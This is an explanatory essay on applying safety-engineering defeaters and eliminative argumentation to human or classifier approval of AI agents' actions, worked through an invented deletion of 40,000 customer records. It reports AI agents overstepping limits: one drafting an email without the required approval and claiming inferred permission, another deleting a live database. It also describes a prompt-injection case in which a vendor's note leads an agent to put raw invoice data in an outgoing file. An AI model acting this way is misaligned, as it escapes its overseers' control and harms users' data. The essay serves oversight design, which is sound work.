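# Defeaters, Eliminative Argumentation and the Approval of AI Agents' Actions

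## Approving an agent's action and arguing that it is safe

A defeater, or doubt, is a reason that, if true, would remove or reduce justified confidence in a claim. Safety engineers look for defeaters in assurance cases, the structured arguments they write to show that a system, such as a reactor's protection system, is safe enough to switch on. One method for doing this, eliminative argumentation, supports a claim by listing the reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one.

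Approving an AI agent's action is a similar decision on a much smaller scale. An agent often asks for permission before it deletes a file or sends a message, and whoever says yes accepts a claim that the action is all right. That person could first list the reasons the approval might be a mistake, then check which of them the evidence has ruled out.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, changing data or sending messages. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes the usual construction as a large language model joined to ordinary software that can call and run external tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software then carries it out. Between the request and its execution, the agent has a proposed action, which is a specific step that it is ready to take but has not yet taken.

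*SemaClaw* (2026) presents a framework for personal agents that pauses the work when an agent tries to use a tool that needs consent. The framework sends the user the tool's name, the exact arguments and a "contextual rationale", and the user may approve, deny or modify the request. The work resumes after an approval, but after a denial the framework notifies the agent, which must find another approach.

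### What the approver sees

An agent's request for approval is usually short. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, lists the fields of a request to run a command. Apart from some identifiers, the main fields are the command, the folder in which it will run and a reason, and all three are optional. The possible answers include accepting the command once, accepting it for the whole session, declining and cancelling. The request has no field for evidence supporting the action or for reasons against it.

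Other systems work much the same way. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, coding agents can present an action and "wait for a yes or no". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running.

Agents ask for approval of only some actions. PegasusAI Studio lets its agents read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders freely, but by default it requires confirmation for writes elsewhere and for every workflow the agent submits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the general pattern an approval gate. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second lets low-risk actions through, and a human decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether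 anyone can undo an action and how much damage it does if it is wrong. Deletion tends to be hard to undo and very damaging if wrong. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a call to a connected app when the tool is labelled "destructive", even if it also has a milder label.

The approver is the person or program that allows, holds or refuses a proposed action. Approvers were usually people, but some coding agents can now send the decision to a second model. OpenAI's Codex sends requests to the user by default, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends them to a second agent instead. This reviewer gets a condensed transcript of the session and the exact request, without the first agent's hidden reasoning, and returns a decision with a rationale. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which its coding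 agent, Claude Code, asks the user before most file edits, commands and network connections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on most of its paid plans, a second model, called a classifier, now checks each action by default instead. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

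Sometimes it is hard to tell who the approver is. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they set the Claude chatbot's permissions to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the call as not requiring approval. When asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

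People who still answer permission requests report a mixture of habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they skim. Some 32% said they look mainly at which file the request names, and 25% at the command or the title. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how carefully people check requests.

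The same people are more cautious about deletion. In the survey, 69% said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files than to grant other requests, and 23% said they would never grant it. One interviewee described asking "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the answer was good enough, doing the deletion by hand. The interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps old versions of files, in case of a mistake. This is already a rough safety argument, since it considers whether the deletion is justified and whether it can be undone.

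### Assurance cases and confirmation bias

Engineers write such arguments out in full. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare an assurance case to a case in court. Just as a prosecutor must argue why the jury should take fingerprints and witnesses to show guilt, an engineer must argue why test results show that a system is safe, reliable or secure.

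An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and inference rules. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test or an inspection. An inference rule is the stated step from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. Goodenough and colleagues sketch a case whose top claim is "The system is safe". The two smaller claims supporting it are that hazard A has been eliminated and that hazard B has been eliminated, and each rests on its own evidence. The rule connecting these two claims to the top one is something like "if all the hazards are gone, the system is safe".

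In the drawing, though, that rule is only an arrow. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a step a warrant, and Goodenough and colleagues note that people often leave it unstated. Writing it down is useful because the rule can cover more than the case does. Here the rule covers all hazards, but the skeleton includes only two. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the author of such a step to add a claim that the list is complete, and to find evidence for that claim too.

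Bloomfield and Rushby trace the practice to the "structured safety case" of the 1970s, which had to explain how a system's design and the tests done during development together ensure safety. In the 1990s, practitioners began to organise the argument as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. Safety cases, the most common kind of assurance case, are now routine in nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, railways and military aviation. In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear site or an offshore platform must produce a safety case, which a government regulator assesses. The company's own engineers or consultants it hires write the case.

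The people who make a safety argument usually want it to succeed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek information that agrees with what one already believes, and to interpret ambiguous information as agreeing too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is a natural worry here because "after all, we are engaged in building a case to support the system."

The form of the argument also encourages an author to favor supporting evidence. Goodenough and colleagues point out that much of the theory of argument deals with rival conclusions, as when a detective weighs which of several suspects robbed a bank. Evidence that doesn't fit one suspect may fit another, so it is still useful. An assurance case instead starts from a single claim and gathers evidence to support it. Goodenough and colleagues treat this as a simplification and bring contrary evidence back in by looking for defeaters. Without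 a step like that, an author can follow the procedure faithfully and never look for contrary evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of evidence that looks strong but provides no support. Suppose a case relies on automated tests, and so needs the claim that the test oracle, the means of judging whether each test passed, is sound. The evidence is that engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system. But the requirements have changed a little since then, and the old validation gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed ones. The evidence would be the same whether or not the oracle is sound for the new version.

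Bloomfield and Rushby express the point with a measure that they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. Write c for the claim, e for the evidence, and P(e | c) for the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. The weight of the evidence is then

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a good validation result at 0.9 if the oracle is sound. If the chance is also 0.9 when the oracle is unsound for the new version, the weight of the evidence is zero. If the chance is only 0.1 when the oracle is unsound, the weight is 0.8. (These numbers are illustrations, and Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" in most cases.) An author who collects only supporting reasons looks at the first probability, which is 0.9 both times, and cannot tell worthless evidence from valuable evidence. Telling them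 apart requires asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

Outside reviewers are supposed to ask that. Bloomfield and Rushby call competent and diligent reviewers a good defence, but observe that they typically take part only occasionally, and mostly toward the end. Review also did not prevent the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that it was safe anyway.

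An approval request tends to be one-sided in the same way, and it is much shorter. If it includes a reason, the reason is normally for going ahead, and even the bare facts can all favour approval. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Partway through, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed that tool and approved that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so every check the approver can make on the request favours approval. Those checks don't reveal that the agent put raw invoice rows in the file several steps earlier.

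### One system over years, one action in seconds

The two practices are only partly alike. An assurance case concerns one system, and its owners maintain the case for as long as the system runs, often for decades. An engineer who finds a gap in the case may have months to commission a test and close it.

An approval concerns one action, and the approver may spend only seconds on it. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each approve or deny 12 actions in a simulated setting. With a conventional prompt, which showed only a short description of the action, the median decision took 16.3 seconds. Other volunteers were shown the action's exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, and their median was only 38.6 seconds. The study was small and exploratory, and no real data was at stake, but it gives a rough idea of how long approvals take.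 Approvers may also face many requests. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of prompts when the user is the one answering them.

A method from nuclear engineering may still be useful for deciding whether to approve a single action, such as a deletion. A deletion can go wrong in far fewer ways than a reactor can, and the list of doubts about it may be short enough to check. Software might also do much of the checking, since it can run a query faster than a person can read a prompt. But the method is applied to one system over years, and we would need to test whether it can improve a decision about one action in the time available.

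### Deleting 40,000 customer records

We can try the method on one invented action. An agent working on a company's customer database proposes to delete 40,000 records as duplicates. The database is live, meaning that the business is running on it at the time.

The claim is that only duplicates will go and that the deletion is reversible. The agent has two pieces of evidence. One is the output of a matching query, a search that compares customer records and picks out those that appear to describe the same customer. The other is a log that records last night's backup as successful. Laid out as an assurance case, with the inference rules filled in, the argument looks like this:

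| Part of the claim | Evidence | Inference rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only duplicates will go | Output of the matching query | If the query picks out a record as a duplicate, it is one |
| The deletion is reversible | Log recording last night's backup as successful | If the backup succeeded, the company can restore what the agent deletes |

Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production (live) database. They attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

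A conventional prompt would show the approver of the 40,000 deletions very little of that table. It would include the delete command and perhaps a line of explanation, such as "Removing duplicate customers, backup confirmed". The approver would have to search the session's history for the query's output and the backup log, and the two inference rules would not appear anywhere.

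## Three kinds of defeater

Engineers sort defeaters by which part of an argument they attack. In the argument for the deletion, a rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence may be faulty, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the inference rule from the evidence to the claim may fail even though the evidence is sound.

### Where the idea comes from

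Lawyers and philosophers worked with defeaters before engineers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one. In 1958 Stephen Toulmin included exceptions, which he called rebuttals, in a general model of argument. His "warrant" is the engineers' inference rule. Goodenough and colleagues explain the model with an example adapted from Toulmin, the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A speaker who can think of exceptions has to weaken the conclusion with a word like "presumably" until they have considered and rejected all the possible exceptions.

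The philosopher John Pollock split these exceptions into two kinds. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) starts from reasons that support a conclusion without proving it. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. A reason to believe it is not red is a rebutting defeater. If someone instead learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not, Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. It is a reason to doubt that the object's appearance shows its real colour, but not a reason to think the object is some other colour.

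Pollock thought these two kinds were enough. In his account a conclusion falls whenever something it rests on falls, so a doubt about the evidence is an attack one step further back. Goodenough and colleagues still find it useful to name undermining defeaters separately, and credit the idea to Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument. They write the general pattern as

if E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

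where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody ever knows the full list of exceptions.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein illustrate all three kinds in *Eliminative Induction* with "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird", which relies on the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly.

- If Tweety is a penguin, the claim is false, and the defeater is rebutting.
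- If Tweety is a bat, the evidence is wrong, and the defeater is undermining. Bats can fly, so the claim is still true, but the argument no longer gives any reason to believe it.
- If Tweety is a juvenile of a species that flies, the defeater is undercutting. Tweety really is a bird, but that doesn't settle whether Tweety can fly yet.

They begin rebutting and undercutting defeaters with "Unless" and undermining ones with "But".

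### Three doubts about the deletion

The 40,000 customer records give an example of each.

The doubt *"unless the list includes two different customers who share a name and a birth date"* is a rebutting defeater. If the matching query treats such a pair as one customer, the agent will delete a real customer's record, and the claim that it will delete only duplicates will be false.

*But the query ran on an old copy of the database.* The output describes the records as they were when someone made the copy, and staff may have corrected some of them since. This doubt is undermining because the output is no longer good evidence that the listed records are duplicates, even though every one of them might still be.

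The doubt "*unless nobody has ever restored one of these backups*" is undercutting. It is a doubt about the rule that if the backup succeeded, the company can restore what the agent deletes. The log may be accurate and the backup may exist, but the company may still be unable to get the records back, perhaps because the backup needs a key that nobody kept.

### Hazards, preconditions, deficits and worries

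A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an agent having permission to delete live records. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, says that a defeater is to an argument what a hazard is to a system. Running a query on an old copy harms nobody, but it is a defeater of the argument for the deletion. Sometimes the same fact is both a hazard and a defeater. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, points out that the presence of a hazard would contradict a claim that the system is safe, so it is a rebutting defeater of that claim.

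A precondition is something that software checks before it lets an action run. Suppose the company's software requires a successful backup from the last 24 hours. If there isn't one, the precondition fails and the software blocks the deletion. But the precondition can pass while a defeater remains, because a backup can succeed and still be impossible to restore.

The term "assurance deficit" comes from Richard Hawkins and colleagues, who proposed in 2011 that engineers write a separate argument about how much confidence a safety argument deserves. According to Goodenough and colleagues, this second argument has to identify the uncertainties in the safety argument, which are the assurance deficits, and show that any that remain are acceptable. A deficit is closer to a gap in knowledge than to a reason for doubt. In the deletion, the deficit is that the approver doesn't know which copy the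 query read, and the defeater is that it read an old one. Finding out which copy it read closes the deficit either way, but removes the defeater only if the query read the live database.

A defeater often starts as a vague worry. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets a reviewer mark part of an argument with a note as loose as "I think there is something wrong here", which someone must later either dismiss or sharpen into a more specific objection. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that several defeaters in the literature are still vague, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work."

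A usable defeater is one for which somebody can say what observation would confirm it or remove it. "Something might go wrong with the deletion" fails this test, since no check could ever remove it. The three doubts above pass:

- For the shared names and birth dates, the approver could compare tax numbers. A pair with different numbers would confirm the doubt, and matching numbers in every pair would remove it.
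- For the old copy, the query's log should show which database it read and when.
- For the backup, an engineer could restore last night's backup to a spare machine and look for the 40,000 records.

### Hard cases

Anyone can restate a doubt as a positive claim. For example, "the query ran on an old copy" becomes "the query ran on the live database", which the author then has to support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems, suggest answering rebutting defeaters this way. Both wordings need the same evidence, so the negative one adds nothing logically. It is useful only if it leads people to look for different things.

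The rewording can also be circular. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against challenging a claim A with "not A" and then answering with "not not A", which is A again. They call a defeater exact if it only negates its target, and exploratory otherwise. "The backup can't be restored" is exact, and people may be tempted to reply "yes, it can". An exploratory defeater would be "Nobody has ever restored one of these backups", which shows what someone needs to test.

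Goodenough and colleagues want every defeater to have exactly one type, but some doubts seem to fit two because the type can depend on the wording. "The list includes two different people who share a name and birth date" is rebutting, because if it is true, the claim is false. "Two people can share a name and birth date, so a match doesn't prove a duplicate" is undercutting, because this list may contain no such pair. Harry's case shows the same distinction. If Harry renounced his citizenship, he is certainly not a citizen. If his parents were both foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him a citizen, but he may have become one later by living in the United Kingdom.

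The doubt about the old copy can also be classified in more than one way. If the evidence is "the query returned 40,000 matches", it is true whichever copy the query read, and the doubt attacks the rule. If the evidence is "the live database contains 40,000 matches", the doubt attacks the evidence. Goodenough and colleagues class "the test results are not for the current system" as undermining, and the old copy is much the same problem. Either way, the approver needs to look at the same log. The three kinds are mainly useful for finding doubts, because the author can check the claim, the evidence and the rule in turn.

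A defeater can itself have a defeater. Suppose the log shows that the query read an old copy. An engineer then discovers that this entry came from a trial run, and that the agent repeated the query on the live database and used that output. The engineer's discovery defeats the doubt, and the output supports the deletion again. Pollock gives a rule for working this out, which can be put in terms of steps that stand or fall:

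1. A step stands if nothing attacks it or anything it rests on.
2. A step also stands if everything it rests on stands and everything that attacks it has fallen.
3. A step falls if something it rests on has fallen, or if something that attacks it stands.

These rules don't settle every case. Pollock imagines two equally reliable friends, one reporting rain and the other sunshine. Each report attacks the other, and the rules don't determine which one stands. He thinks a reasonable person would believe neither. What to do is a separate question. Someone choosing between two equally good picnic sites can pick at random, but a doctor torn between two diagnoses should not if the wrong treatment could make the patient much worse. An approver with two logs that conflict about which database the query read is more like the doctor.

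If a defeater in an assurance case is true, the engineers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too. Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception, for a flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. If the defeater is false, the engineers can keep it as a comment for later readers who may have the same doubt.

### Rushby's indefeasibility criterion

If one new fact can defeat an argument and another can rescue it, an approver needs some idea of when to stop looking. Rushby borrows a standard from the theory of knowledge and introduces it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she had a reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say she knew the time. One remedy is to count a belief as knowledge only if it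 also has no defeaters. Alice's belief has one, because the clock has stopped.

Rushby applies this to assurance cases, where an argument is indefeasible if no new information would make people withdraw their belief in it, "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any". For the deletion, this would mean that nothing else the approver could learn would change the decision.

The criterion should be amended to rule out only defeaters that are not themselves defeated, as the case of Tom Grabit shows. Someone sees Tom steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. The witness also doesn't know that she has dementia and that there is no twin. Her statement is a defeater, but her dementia defeats it, so the witness was right to believe what they saw. Rushby admits that this change seems to invite an infinite regress,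 and leaves the problem to philosophers.

Nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby's answer to this objection is the separate claim of completeness that he and Bloomfield ask for in *Assurance 2.0*. For a list of hazards, the evidence for that claim would cover the method the engineers used to find them, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before. Rushby concedes that the engineers still can't be certain the list is complete, but reviewers can now see that assumption and challenge it.

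This answer is only partial, because reviewers can judge how well someone searched, but even a good search can miss a defeater that matters. Goodenough and colleagues set a less demanding standard, that engineers identify as many defeaters as is "reasonable and practicable", which is more realistic for approving a single action. Rushby's approach also requires engineers to list the possibilities in advance. He thinks they can do this for conventional aircraft, but that it is harder for self-driving cars, because their software may be opaque and other road users may behave unexpectedly. An agent that picks its own commands presents some of the same difficulties.

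Rushby accepts that some weaknesses in engineers' evidence will remain. Testing, for example, is always incomplete because it only samples what a system can do, but engineers can decide how much they need. He calls this kind of weakness "graduated". A "noetic" defeater means that something is wrong or missing which makes the evidence worthless, so engineers have to eliminate it. If the approver checks 200 of the 40,000 records by hand, the remaining doubt is graduated, and checking more records would reduce it. But if the query ran on an old copy, the defeater is noetic, and checking more of the output against that copy would not help.

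### A taxonomy and a standard card

An author can use the three kinds to decide which parts of an argument to check, but not to identify what might have gone wrong there. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to supply a checklist. They searched for papers published from 2004 to 2024 that contained safety arguments, and kept those that included defeaters, which many published arguments lacked. Including their own safety arguments for small drones, they had six arguments from ten papers. Two team members independently labelled each new defeater, and the team then merged overlapping labels into seven categories.

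The table gives one of their drone examples for each category, shortened, and an invented counterpart for the deletion.

| Category | Drone example | Counterpart for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery has had no faults before, so it is healthy | Earlier clean-ups caused no complaints, so this one is safe |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission | Staff are editing customer records while the deletion runs |
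| Evidence validity | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulent winds | The query ran on an old copy |
| Requirements | The diagnostics don't cover the communications system | Nobody has defined what counts as a duplicate |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no spare | The only backup is on the same server as the database |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the communications system | Someone planted text in a record to make the agent delete others |
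| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle | An undocumented program still uses some of the records |

Six arguments is a small base for a general checklist, and the examples in the paper all concern small drones. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a list drawn from past papers may miss new kinds of problem. They also worry that people who follow the list too closely will be less inventive. They left user studies for later, so the paper doesn't show that the list helps anyone find more defeaters.

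In June 2026 much the same team proposed a standard form for writing down a single defeater, the Defeater Card. They drew on 46 papers, including some on the documentation of AI systems, and derived 16 criteria for what a good record should contain. Each card has basic details, six questions and a space for comments. Here are its fields, with invented entries for the doubt about the old copy:

| Part of the card | Fields | Entry for the deletion |
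|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | Type: evidence validity. Status: open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The query's output may come from an old copy. The approver raised this |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity or potential impact | Records may have changed since. The agent could delete real customers |
| Who? | Automated tools, people and their expertise | A database engineer |
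| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life | Whenever the agent queries a copy |
| Where? | Component, operational context | Customer database, during a clean-up |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | Read the log and, if necessary, rerun the query on the live database. Records may still change before the deletion |
| Additional comments | Notes | None |

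One of the team's own cards gives a reason to doubt that a drone can reliably detect nearby aircraft. The drone combines several sensors, on the assumption that together they are more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card lists keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun as a partial fix, available only on some aircraft.

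Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users, and they warn that people could still leave out serious doubts or add trivial ones to make an argument look stronger. The card also has no separate field for the observation that would remove a doubt. The closest is "How?", which covers how people detect, monitor or mitigate the problem. For a single deletion, an approver would need that entry most, while the fields for version, frequency and phase matter more for a system that people will maintain for years.

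## How eliminative argumentation works

Eliminative argumentation builds a whole argument by searching for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted it for assurance cases.

In eliminative argumentation, Goodenough and colleagues consider a successful test meaningless until someone says which doubt it removes, whereas engineers usually treat it as support for a claim. For the 40,000 customer records, the backup log removes the doubt about whether last night's backup succeeded, but not about whether it can be restored.

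### The procedure

Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate the method on a medical device with a keypad, where a user who misreads a key could enter the wrong setting. The steps are these:

1. State the claim. In the example, it is that the keypad markings are unambiguous.
2. List the rebutting doubts. Experts might find markings that are ambiguous, or users might make errors because they misread a key.
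3. Attach evidence against each doubt. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors.
4. Doubt the evidence. The reviewers may have looked at an out-of-date design, or the logs may be inaccurate.
5. State each inference rule and doubt it. One rule is that if users made no errors, the markings are unambiguous. It can fail if there were too few trials, if the users were atypical or if they used the keypad in atypical conditions.
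6. Refine general doubts into specific ones.
7. Mark each end point of the argument as removed, assumed acceptable or residual.

Goodenough and colleagues suggest listing the doubts before thinking about how to remove them, since the doubts determine what evidence the author needs.

Goodenough illustrates refinement with static analysis, in which a tool inspects a program's code without running it. When the tool reports no errors, the general doubt is that the analysis missed something. Goodenough splits this into four doubts, each of which calls for a different check: the tool can't detect some kinds of error, someone used the tool incorrectly, a person reviewing its warnings missed a real error, or some of the code never went through the tool.

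A doubt at an end point of the argument counts as removed once the evidence shows it is false and nobody has a credible doubt about that evidence. Authors can also stop at a statement they find obvious enough to accept. One doubt in the keypad example is that the review process was deficient. Goodenough and colleagues answer that the reviewers followed accepted practice, and they accept this without further support. Doubts that remain at the time of the decision are called residual. The keypad example has two, about atypical users and atypical conditions. Its argument contains eight doubts, but only the six at the end points count, because they have replaced the two general ones. Four of the six have been removed, so the result is 4|6, read "four out of six", which is a grade of support and not a probability.

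### The deletion as a tree of doubts

The same procedure gives five end doubts about the deletion, labelled D1 to D5:

- Claim: only duplicates will go, and the deletion is reversible
  - Only duplicates will go
    - D1, rebutting: unless the query matched different people as duplicates. *Removed*
    - Evidence: the output of the matching query
      - D3, undermining: but the query ran on an old copy of the database. *Removed*
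    - Inference rule: if the query picks out a record as a duplicate, it is one
      - D5, undercutting: unless the matching rule fails on imported records. *Open*
  - The deletion is reversible
    - D2, rebutting: unless live orders refer to the records. *Removed*
    - Evidence: the log that records last night's backup as successful. *Assumed acceptable*
    - Inference rule: if the backup succeeded, the company can restore what the agent deletes
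      - D4, undercutting: unless nobody has ever restored one of these backups. *Open*

D2 is about orders that the company is still handling. In some databases, deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. An order placed this morning isn't in last night's backup, so the company couldn't get it back.

D5 is about the matching rule, the test that the query applies to names and birth dates. Suppose the company once bought a smaller firm and imported its customer records. Someone who was a customer of both firms now has two records, each with its own contract. The records have the same name, birth date and tax number because they describe one person. But they aren't duplicates, and deleting either would destroy a contract. D5 can therefore be true even though the evidence has removed D1.

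The next table is a record of doubts, a list attached to a proposed action. For each doubt, it gives the evidence that would remove the doubt and whether that evidence has been obtained.

| Doubt | Evidence that would settle it | In hand? |
|---|---|---|
| D1: different people matched as duplicates | The tax numbers in every matched pair | Yes. They agree in every pair |
| D2: live orders refer to the records | A search of the live database for open orders linked to the 40,000 records | Yes. It found none |
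| D3: the query ran on an old copy | The query's log | Yes. The query read the live database this morning |
| D4: nobody has test-restored a backup | A restore of last night's backup to a spare machine, and a search there for the 40,000 records | No |
| D5: the matching rule fails on imported records | A comparison of each imported record on the list, field by field, with the record the company will keep | No |

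An author could also doubt the tax numbers, since a clerk may have mistyped some. But a typing error would rarely give two people with the same name and birth date the same tax number too, so it is reasonable to stop there. The search for live orders is less secure because a customer could place an order a minute after the search ends, so the software should repeat it just before deleting anything.

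Evidence can also confirm a doubt. Suppose the tax numbers had differed in 12 of the pairs. Goodenough lists several responses to evidence that contradicts a claim: fix the problem, narrow the claim, show that the contrary evidence is itself mistaken, or accept it and have less confidence in the claim. Here, the agent could take the 12 pairs off its list, an engineer could show that the differences were typing errors, or the company could go ahead and accept that it may lose 12 real customers' records.

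### Evidence that is not available yet

Two doubts about the deletion are still open because nobody has run a check. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, proposed a standard way to record this situation. An author lists the missing evidence in the argument alongside the evidence in hand, and states how much confidence each combination would justify. The author marks acceptable evidence "OK", unavailable evidence "UNA", a part of the argument that still needs work "UND" and a doubt that remains "RES".

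Their simplest example is a software routine that sorts a list. The doubt is that the routine has a defect. There are three pieces of evidence against it:

- records of a code inspection, marked OK
- the results of tests on the routine, marked OK
- a formal proof that the routine is correct, marked UNA.

Two inference rules determine how much confidence this evidence gives that the routine has no defect. If the inspection and the tests are both good, confidence is only moderate, because inspecting and testing software never rule out every defect. If the proof is also available, confidence rises.

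Even a proof would leave some doubts. *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same three kinds of doubt to arguments that rest on proofs. The proof might contain a mistake, for example, or it might be about a model of the routine that differs from the code the computer runs.

Diemert and colleagues also apply the pattern to part of an argument about air traffic control, where one missing document weakens a conclusion several steps above it. Controllers give each aircraft a code that the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft have the same code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. One doubt is that an aircraft arriving from elsewhere may bring a code already in use. The answer relies partly on simulations of how well the software detects duplicate codes, but the simulations may have covered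 too few situations. An analysis of their coverage would give high confidence on this point, but it is unavailable. Confidence is therefore low, and the engineers can't remove the doubt about arriving aircraft with high confidence.

D4 fits the pattern well. An author might claim low confidence that the company can restore the records if the only evidence is the backup log, and high confidence if a test restore succeeds. The approver would then know how much confidence an hour or two of an engineer's time could add. The grades are a matter of judgement, though. Diemert and colleagues say authors should explain them, but leave open how to combine several grades when some doubt remains under each piece of evidence.

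### Two forms of argument

Goodenough and colleagues structure the case around doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument, in which smaller claims and evidence support the main claim, and reviewers attach defeaters to the parts they question.

Their example is a new electric light. The positive argument is that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. The eliminative argument starts from the claim that the light is faulty and tries to refute every reason it might be. Bloomfield and colleagues can represent this within their own method with an exact defeater, which negates the claim it attacks. An author who prefers eliminative argumentation puts one near the top of the case and then tries to refute it. Because this defeater is a step in the argument, refuting it establishes the claim. Refuting an ordinary defeater only removes an objection, and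 the claim still needs its own support.

To work out which parts of a case stand, Bloomfield and colleagues assess each claim as true, false or unsupported. The effect of a defeater depends on its type:

| The defeater is | Effect on the claim if the defeater is ordinary | Effect on the claim if the defeater is exact |
|---|---|---|
| False | None | The claim is true |
| True | The claim is unsupported | The claim is false |
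| Unsupported, including not yet investigated | The claim is unsupported | The claim is unsupported |

A true ordinary defeater may only call a claim into question, which leaves the claim unsupported rather than false. A claim that rests on several smaller claims is true only if all of them are, so one open doubt leaves every claim above it unsupported. In the light example, a reviewer objects that the bulb, switch and wiring might work today and fail next week. Nobody has ruled that out, so the claim that the light is OK becomes unsupported, and the authors have to expand the argument to cover the future.

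Under this strict rule, D4 leaves "the deletion is reversible" unsupported, and with it the whole claim, even though the evidence has removed three of the five doubts. Settling D4 wouldn't be enough, because D5 has the same effect through the other half of the claim. The argument can be closed only if each open doubt is either settled or accepted by someone as a residual risk. That person must explain why the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and the harm it could do, and the rules then treat the doubt as false.

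The two forms also differ over what removing a doubt achieves. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, distinguishes three interpretations:

- On the eliminative interpretation, removing a doubt adds support to the claim.
- On the deductive interpretation, it only gives back the support that the doubt had taken away.
- On the strict interpretation, any unresolved doubt defeats the claim, however much other support it has.

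Suppose an agent had no matching query and no other positive reason to think the records were duplicates, but someone had removed every doubt on a short list. The claim that the records are duplicates could still reach the highest level of support on the eliminative interpretation, though it would remain uncertain on the deductive one. Diemert warns authors who use the eliminative interpretation to make sure their claims also have adequate positive support. That seems right for an agent's actions, since otherwise a short, undemanding list of doubts would justify almost anything.

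In practice, the two forms have become more alike. The original version of eliminative argumentation didn't let smaller claims support a larger one, but Diemert and colleagues allow this because they found it useful. Diemert's later diagrams show positive arguments with defeaters attached, much as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend.

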